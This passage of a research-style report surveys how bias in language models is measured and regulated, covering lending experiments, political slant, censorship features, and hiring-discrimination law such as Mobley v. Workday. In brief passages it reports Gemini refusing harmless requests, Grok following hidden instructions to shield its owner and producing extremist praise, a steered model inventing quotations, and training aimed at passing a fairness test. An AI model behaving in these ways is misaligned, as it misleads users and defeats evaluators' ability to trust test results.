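An experiment at natural strength could decide whether a model uses race in ordinary cases. The auditor would take matched pairs close to the approval threshold and exchange only their positions along the race direction, giving each applicant the position of the other. This is the same idea as Vig and colleagues' indirect effect. The auditor would record how far the approval score moves, because a count of reversed decisions misses small effects, and repeat the exchange with random and same-race vectors of equal length. Names that played no part in finding the direction would show whether the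 result generalises. Strong steering, again with random vectors of equal length, would then separate the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Exchange at natural strength | Strong racial steering | Equally strong random steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering merely disrupts the model | No consistent change | Decisions flip | Decisions flip |
| The model has a response to race that ordinary cases don't trigger | No consistent change | Decisions flip | Few flips |
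| The model uses race, but another route cancels the effect | Scores shift consistently | Decisions flip | Few flips |

The mortgage study provides data for only the third column. Liu and Chen's results suggest that, as a further precaution, auditors check whether the effect remains when they hold later neurons within their normal range.

Even a clear result would apply only to race as names convey it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) varied the neighbourhood instead, using 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Four open models saw each application once with its original neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Nothing else changed. Three of the models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest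 gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 55% of the original versions and 34% of the altered ones. Instructions against bias did not reliably reduce the gaps.

The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, a stronger cue than a postcode alone. Still, this was the same Llama-3.1-8B that had treated Black and White names alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, and steering had not reliably flipped its decisions. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. When it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for the version in the minority district, so that applicant would have more to fix before reapplying.

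## Political slant and the influence of developers, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot that favours one party or government may have learned the preference from web text, or its developer may have introduced it. A developer can do this, with or without a political motive, through the choice of training text, the later training that shapes the model's answers, or the hidden instructions (the "system prompt") that accompany each user's message.

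### Before and after later training

An auditor can narrow down the source of a political slant by changing one thing at a time. If a base model is neutral but becomes slanted after further training, web text alone doesn't explain the slant. If the same model gives slanted answers only when the company's hidden instructions are present, the instructions are responsible. Comparing models from different countries is less conclusive, because their developers may differ in training text as well as in aims.

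Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models from seven developers with their further-trained versions. Each prompt described an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries and also asked which had acted less justifiably. They then kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred country usually changed with the question, as it should. The score is the log odds of favouring China, so 0 is neutral and 2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. With English prompts, the Chinese models scored:

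| Model | Base | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | 2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Further training moved the three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, against China by 0.72 to 2.04. In all, six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", to one called "Bretherland", so it wasn't only repeating facts about real countries. But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, its score fell to 0.84 and its final choices were almost evenly split. The base models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't bring out. Bladon and Bent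 also can't tell whether Alibaba wanted Qwen to favour China or whether this was a side effect of training for something else.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence that points towards the data. They used language models to label samples of the text behind three model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the text for base models and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in the examples for later training. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration or welfare, they calculated the text's stance from the number of documents supporting a policy, $S$, and opposing it, $O$:

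$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The researchers compared these stances with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. For OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the data from every training stage, the correlation across the eight issues between the stances in the web text and the base model's answers was already 0.92, and it was 0.96 after the first stage of later training. The base model leaned the same way as the finished model, but less strongly.

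These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The stances of the four collections of base-model text had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would match another model's data nearly as well as its own. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so a model that doubled every stance in its data would still correlate perfectly with it. Later training could therefore have made the slant much stronger. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that further training had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on several, including stay-at-home parenting.

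The two main studies are compatible because the questions in one were about rival countries and those in the other were mostly about domestic policy. A general lean to the left could come from web text, while a preference for the maker's country could come from later training. Developers also influence the data itself. The most one-sided documents in OLMo 3's training were among the examples its developer had selected for the later stages.

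### Models from different countries

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They used plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" instead of asking for opinions. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

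American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the developer, but the developer's region still mattered when the researchers averaged over languages. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and minority rights, and Baidu's model seemed closer to the Chinese government's outlook than Alibaba's did.

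Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' design choices, including the selection of training text, matter in addition to the text available in each language. They say they did not identify causes, so the "creators" in their title may have influenced the models unintentionally.

The result also depends on the task. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and measured whether the summaries were closer to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's summaries leaned furthest right, but the differences between models were tiny.

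### Parliamentary votes and the trouble with questionnaires

Many early studies gave chatbots the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic axis and a social one, and concluded that the chatbots were left-wing and libertarian. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instruction, the language and the answer format all shifted the scores considerably.

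They also worked out the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 of the 62 questions affect the economic score, and changing one of those answers from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A few unstable answers can therefore change a model's score noticeably. Random answers produce a score near zero, so a small model that scores near zero may be answering at random rather than expressing moderate views.

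In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) reversed the sense of their yes-or-no questions, and most models' answers shifted in unexpected ways. This suggests that the models had been responding partly to a familiar format.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test by asking models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and comparing the results with the parties' actual votes. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, to leave out persuasive language. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the instruction changed some individual votes, mainly in smaller models, but not the overall pattern in the Dutch and Norwegian tests.

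Agreement can mislead, however. A model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. Chen and colleagues also ran a matched test that avoids this difficulty. They kept the motion the same and changed only the party said to have proposed it. If $R(p,i)$ is 1 when the model supports motion $i$ from party $p$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $R(-,i)$ is its vote when the prompt names no party, the party's score is

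$$\text{EBI}(p) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R(p,i) - R(-,i)\right)$$

A model that supports 60 of 100 unattributed motions, but only 45 when the same motions appear to come from a certain party, scores −15 for that party. Right-wing parties got the most consistently negative scores, especially from GPT-4o mini. These scores are the study's best evidence of bias, because the content of the motions can't explain them. The models were old and mostly small by the standards of 2026, and the test doesn't show where the bias came from.

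### A partisan direction in Llama

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for partisanship in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, labelled by party. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the activations at the end of each tweet and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers, then improved and levelled off from about layer 14 of 32. At layer 18, the probe's direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945.

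Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable there and enough layers followed for a change to take effect. Tam tested 150 unfinished sentences and questions, either removing the activations' component along the direction or pushing the activations towards one party by 15% to 30% of their size. Given "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about "comprehensive health insurance coverage" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. Asked where to move in the United States, it suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on home energy hardly changed.

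The steered model also invented quotations from real politicians who would plausibly hold the view. Steering it to the right produced a claim about a "massive tax increase" attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could find no source for it. A company that used steering to balance a chatbot might get false quotations along with the change in tone.

Steering didn't always have the effect that the labels imply. When steered right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, citing medical charities. Removing the direction made the model's description of Bernie Sanders bland, but its wording remained conservative on Medicare for All and left-leaning on other subjects. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction. The proof in *LEACE* supports this explanation, because Tam removed the probe's direction instead of the difference between the parties' average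 activations. The two directions must differ, since the difference between the averages separated the parties with an AUC of only 0.715.

The paper shows selected outputs but doesn't count how often each effect occurred or describe a comparison with random pushes of equal size. It also doesn't include examples of the model's completions without steering, so readers can't tell how often the model invents quotations anyway. One invented newspaper byline appeared after Tam had removed the partisan direction.

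Tam's experiment shows that one small model represents the difference between Republican and Democratic tweets as a direction, and that pushing the model strongly along that direction changes what it writes. Tam also argues that language models infer their users' politics and reflect them back, but the experiment doesn't test this because it didn't vary the user's politics. Anthropic had already shifted Claude's answers on abortion and immigration by steering individual features. Neither experiment shows where a political slant comes from. Tam proposes repeating the analysis on base and further-trained models to find out at which stage of training it appears.

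### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese models are useful for testing internal methods because their unusual behaviour on certain subjects is easy to observe. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to separate 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet from 24 similar questions on other subjects. The probes were right every time in all nine models, but they did equally well at separating food from technology, and even at memorising randomly shuffled labels.

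Frank therefore trained the probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy was still between 94% and 100%, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99% on this test, so a model can represent a subject as sensitive in China even when its developer has no reason to censor it.

To find out whether the representation affects answers, Frank changed the activations $h$ along the sensitivity direction $\hat v$:

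$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

In three of four models, this edit led to accurate answers, while the fourth often substituted wrong historical events. Frank describes the edit as removal, but $\alpha = 1$ would be enough to remove the component. At $\alpha = 2$, Qwen3-8B still refused most of the questions it had refused before the edit, and it stopped refusing only at $\alpha = 8$. If a question's position along the direction is 3, these settings move it to −3 and −21. The experiment therefore shows that a strong push away from "sensitive" produces answers, but not that removing the signal would end the censorship. As controls, Frank also pushed along directions for sentiment and formality and along random ones, and concludes from the results that the effect was specific to the political direction.

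Counting refusals can miss censorship. Over three generations of Qwen models, refusals in Frank's tests fell from 25% to zero, while the answers' rating for following the Communist Party's account rose to the maximum. A language model gave these ratings, and Frank found that language models used as judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on censored topics usually contained more of the relevant terms than its final answer did.

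Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for differences between models without choosing a subject in advance. Their method extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, A and B, at once. It divides the dictionary into features that belong only to A, features that belong only to B, and a shared set $S$, then rebuilds each model's activations from its own features and the shared ones:

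$$\hat{x}_A = \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's strength and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its directions in the two models. In earlier versions every feature could help to rebuild both models, so training favoured shared features and tended to hide the differences.

Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen that they called "CCP alignment". When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and when they strengthened it, Qwen produced propaganda. In Llama they found a feature for "American exceptionalism". Strengthening it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect, so there is little evidence that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers. The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs, and the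 Llama feature appeared in four of the five.

Most features unique to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening and then running other tests. Earlier work had led them to expect the political features, but they were surprised to find a feature in an OpenAI model that made it refuse requests for copyrighted text.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, cautions that the method doesn't determine whether a feature came from deliberate training or indirectly from the data. Documents can provide evidence of developers' motives that activations can't. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers there a known reason to train for such behaviour, though this doesn't prove that a particular feature resulted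 from the rules.

### Gemini's images and Grok's instructions

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of people of several races when users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and America's founding fathers. Within days, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan didn't specify how much of the tuning was in the weights and how much was in software around the model.

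The fault came from an attempt to correct another bias, the tendency of image generators trained on web pictures to show mostly white people in many roles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $90 billion in market value in one day soon afterwards. That August, Google used a new image model to restore pictures of people, at first for paying users. Critics continued to cite the episode as proof that technology companies build their politics into AI.

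Grok's failures in 2025 are easier to trace. In February, users found a hidden instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the instructions without authorisation. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing the instructions.

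In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to a software update that was active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI deleted the instructions and said the underlying language model was not the cause. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. The commercial damage seems to have been limited, since within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

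An audit of Grok's weights could have missed all three faults. A chatbot's answer depends on its weights, its hidden instructions, the user's message and any posts or web pages it retrieves. An auditor who examines only the weights has to supply the rest, and the faulty behaviour may not appear without the faulty instructions. Companies can also change the instructions in minutes, at any time after an audit. An auditor therefore needs the exact instructions in use and a record of every change, and should ask the model the same questions with and without the instructions. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders do this, but it didn't prevent the July failure.

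The weights still matter because they determine how strongly a model responds to instructions. When Bianchi and colleagues told models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing adviser, most changed few of their answers, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano changed many. Slanted example answers in the user's message had more effect than these instructions. Instructions to be neutral also don't reliably remove a slant in the weights. Telling Qwen 2.5 to answer "as neutrally as possible" left more than half of the preference for China that Bladon and Bent had measured.

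### Federal rules on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cited pictures like Gemini's as an example of the problem. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and the agency cancels the contract, the supplier may have to pay to shut the system down.

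That December, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into contracts for language models and to collect basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. Agencies that need more can ask about training, hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. The order says the guidance should let suppliers comply by disclosing such material and, where practicable, should avoid requiring them to hand over weights. That approach would work better for a fault like Grok's, which was in the instructions, than for a preference that later training has left in the weights.

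The word "intentionally" is also hard to apply, because none of the comparisons or internal methods described here can distinguish a slant the developer wanted from one it produced by accident. As with other kinds of bias, evidence of intent would have to come from the developer's documents.

The larger dispute is over whether neutrality can be defined. Supporters of the order can point out that the Gemini pictures were recognizably wrong without any theory of neutrality, but this was because they contained a factual error, and most political questions have no factual answer. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself cultural and ideological, so rules that enforce it are open to political abuse. The order illustrates their concern by naming one side's ideas as dogma. Debevc and colleagues note that the middle of the Political Compass needn't match mainstream opinion in any particular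 society. Giving every opinion equal space isn't workable either, because, as Ceron and colleagues observe, that would include defenses of Nazism. Buyl and colleagues would rather have governments require openness about design choices, which is close to the disclosure that the order accepts from suppliers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

Both companies test how a chatbot handles political requests rather than where it falls on the political spectrum. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from viewpoints that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model checks each answer for five faults: presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's view, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its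 models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on emotionally charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

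Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed and equally willing to help, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the chatbot refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran some of these models with their hidden instructions and others without, so the ranking doesn't compare the models' weights alone.

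Paired requests resemble the matched-pair tests used to detect discrimination in hiring, and they don't require anyone to decide where the political centre is. But they assume that both requests deserve equally good answers, which is doubtful when the evidence strongly favours one side. Both companies also relied mainly on their own models as judges, although Anthropic repeated part of its scoring with GPT-5.

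Developers can also train a model to score well on the test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs from the categories and task types in Anthropic's data set and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B to be more even-handed. A model that scores higher after such training may have become fairer in general, or only on requests that resemble the test.

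## Legal liability and audit duties up to late 2026

Most US lawsuits over biased hiring software rely on laws that Congress passed long before employers used neural networks. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people. Most of the rulings so far on how these laws apply to AI come from a single case, brought against a software vendor under all three.

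### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so the software could have inferred his race and approximate age.

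Workday argued that these laws apply to employers and not to software vendors, but all three define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that a vendor becomes an agent when employers hand over a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor does it with people or with software. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

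Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know this. They accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would fail against the employers, which would leave nobody liable unless the vendor was.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. That left disparate impact. A plaintiff making this claim has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. At this stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She compared his rejections to a single employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

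The comparison was enough to let the case continue, but it is weak statistical evidence. All the applications came from one person, so any flaw in his résumé would have affected them all. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with this average chance each time would have about a one in 2,700 chance of 100 straight rejections, compared with 37% for someone with a 1% chance each time.

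In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday said it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin answered that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject people by itself. She considered the applicants' situations similar enough for a collective claim because they shared one central question, whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40.

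Three more named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, joined later, and the case grew to include sex discrimination and California law. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts in other regions had decided the opposite, so a higher court could still overturn her ruling. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but she refused. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case timeline lists that decision on 6 July.

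On 22 June Lin had also let the California claims proceed, although some of the applicants and jobs were in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In the same ruling, Lin let Hughes proceed with her claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed Rowe's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so the dismissal doesn't bear on whether such bias exists.

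### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments.

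Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these 15,000 people. Employers can turn the features on or off, and Workday says the employers' own recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs have not yet produced the main statistical evidence for their age case.

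Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would measure the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants, both at employers with the features on and at employers with them off.

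Workday's public defence is that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Even if true, this would mainly answer a claim of disparate treatment, since proxies for those traits can still cause a disparate impact. The plaintiffs also can't assume which group a proxy favours. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from Morehouse and Howard, so only tests of Workday's own tools can establish how those tools treat a Morehouse degree.

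### A credit-reporting claim and an age-discrimination settlement

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also regulates background reports on job applicants. Eightfold's software predicts whether an applicant will suit a job and, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), applies labels such as "team player" and "introvert". ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes the central theory of *Kistler v. Eightfold*, that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Act.

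If it is, applicants have a right to know about the report, authorise it and dispute errors in it. The plaintiffs say they had none of these protections, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that employers use internally on information applicants have provided, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also gathered data from unverified outside sources.

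Applicants benefit because they don't have to prove a disparity between groups or examine the model's internals. A right to see the report could also help them uncover a proxy. But the law mainly protects people against secret or inaccurate files, so a biased score calculated from accurate facts might leave an applicant with nothing to correct.

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors, was much simpler. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified Americans as a result. One applicant noticed after submitting two applications that differed only in date of birth, in effect a matched-pair test, and getting an interview offer only for the younger version. In 2023 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to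 adopt anti-discrimination policies, train its staff and invite rejected applicants to reapply if it resumed hiring in the United States.

The payment comes to about $1,800 for each of the 200 people. The case set no precedent for neural networks, because the alleged rule was explicit and anyone reading the code could have found it.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

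If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates adverse impact ratios from selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor counts everyone who scored above the sample's median as selected. The auditor does this calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, so an audit that satisfies it would not address two of the main claims against Workday.

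Using the median can also hide differences among the strongest applicants. If half of each of two equal-sized groups scores above the median, the ratio is 1. But if 15% of one group and 5% of the other reach the top tenth, the ratio is 0.33 for an employer that interviews only the top tenth. This problem can arise in practice. Karvonen and Marks found that bias in some models reappeared when they told the models to accept only the top 10%.

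The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. People who say a tool has "passed" usually mean its ratios are above 0.8, the rule of thumb in the EEOC guidelines.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or doesn't need an audit, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

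Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been light. The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. New York's state comptroller reviewed the same companies for an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a company that complies may learn little about particular jobs. Stanford research from 2026, which Sellers describes, found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results while still screening out some groups in particular roles. An invented example shows how:

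| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 540 of 900 | 540 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Accounting | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 560 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 0.98 |

The warehouse applicants outnumber the accounting applicants nine to one, so their equal treatment nearly hides the gap in accounting. The problem can be worse when a vendor pools data from many employers, which the city's rules allow in some circumstances. Auditing each job separately would reveal the gap, but the smaller samples would make the ratios less reliable.

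### The changes of 2026

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory in enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion rejecting the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines as unconstitutional.

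The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private applicants can still sue under it. Lin's June and July rulings in *Mobley* came after the opinion. The opinion may still matter in court, because judges sometimes give weight to an agency's view of an unclear law. In March, Lin relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding position that the ADEA protects applicants. If the EEOC changes its position, plaintiffs lose some of that support.

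States have moved in different directions. Colorado had planned to require employers, from the end of June 2026, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but replaced that duty with disclosure rules that apply from January 2027. Applicants will learn that a system assessed them, but the rules don't require anyone to look for bias. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Lin had already found the underlying principle in federal law, that an employer can't escape responsibility by delegating a decision.

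The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine their training data for bias and keep technical documentation, among other duties. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them until December 2027. Older European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

The EU also made some audits easier. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which auditors may need to compare groups. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would work and if they restricted access to it and deleted it afterwards. The new Article 4a extends this permission to more systems and to the organisations that use them.

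In May 2025 Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it had no group-membership data for the data it used to evaluate bias (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2025). A company can still test for bias without such records, for instance by changing names in matched pairs. Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions using only invented people. But to check whether a correction works for real applicants, including those whose data contain less obvious proxies for group membership, an auditor needs to know which groups they belong to.

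### Whether evidence from inside a model can prove disparate treatment

Two points of US law are fairly settled. First, knowing that a neutral practice harms a group does not amount to intending the harm. Lin applied this rule when she dismissed Mobley's intent claims, though she said he could ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerged. Second, an explicit rule based on a protected attribute is disparate treatment even if nobody was hostile. The Supreme Court held this in 1991 in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls*, a case about a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead.

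A neural network that relies on race falls between the two, because nobody wrote a rule but the applicant's race still changes the decision. Title VII forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test for this wording, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A plaintiff could argue that a matched-pair test does this, and that swapping two applicants' positions along a race direction does the same inside the network.

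The counter-argument is that the Supreme Court's cases concerned people who acted knowingly, whereas an employer that bought a model in good faith may not have known that race affected it. Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that disparate-treatment law, with its focus on intent, is poorly suited to discrimination that arises by accident from data. If they are right, a plaintiff would usually need documents or testimony as well as evidence from the model's activations.

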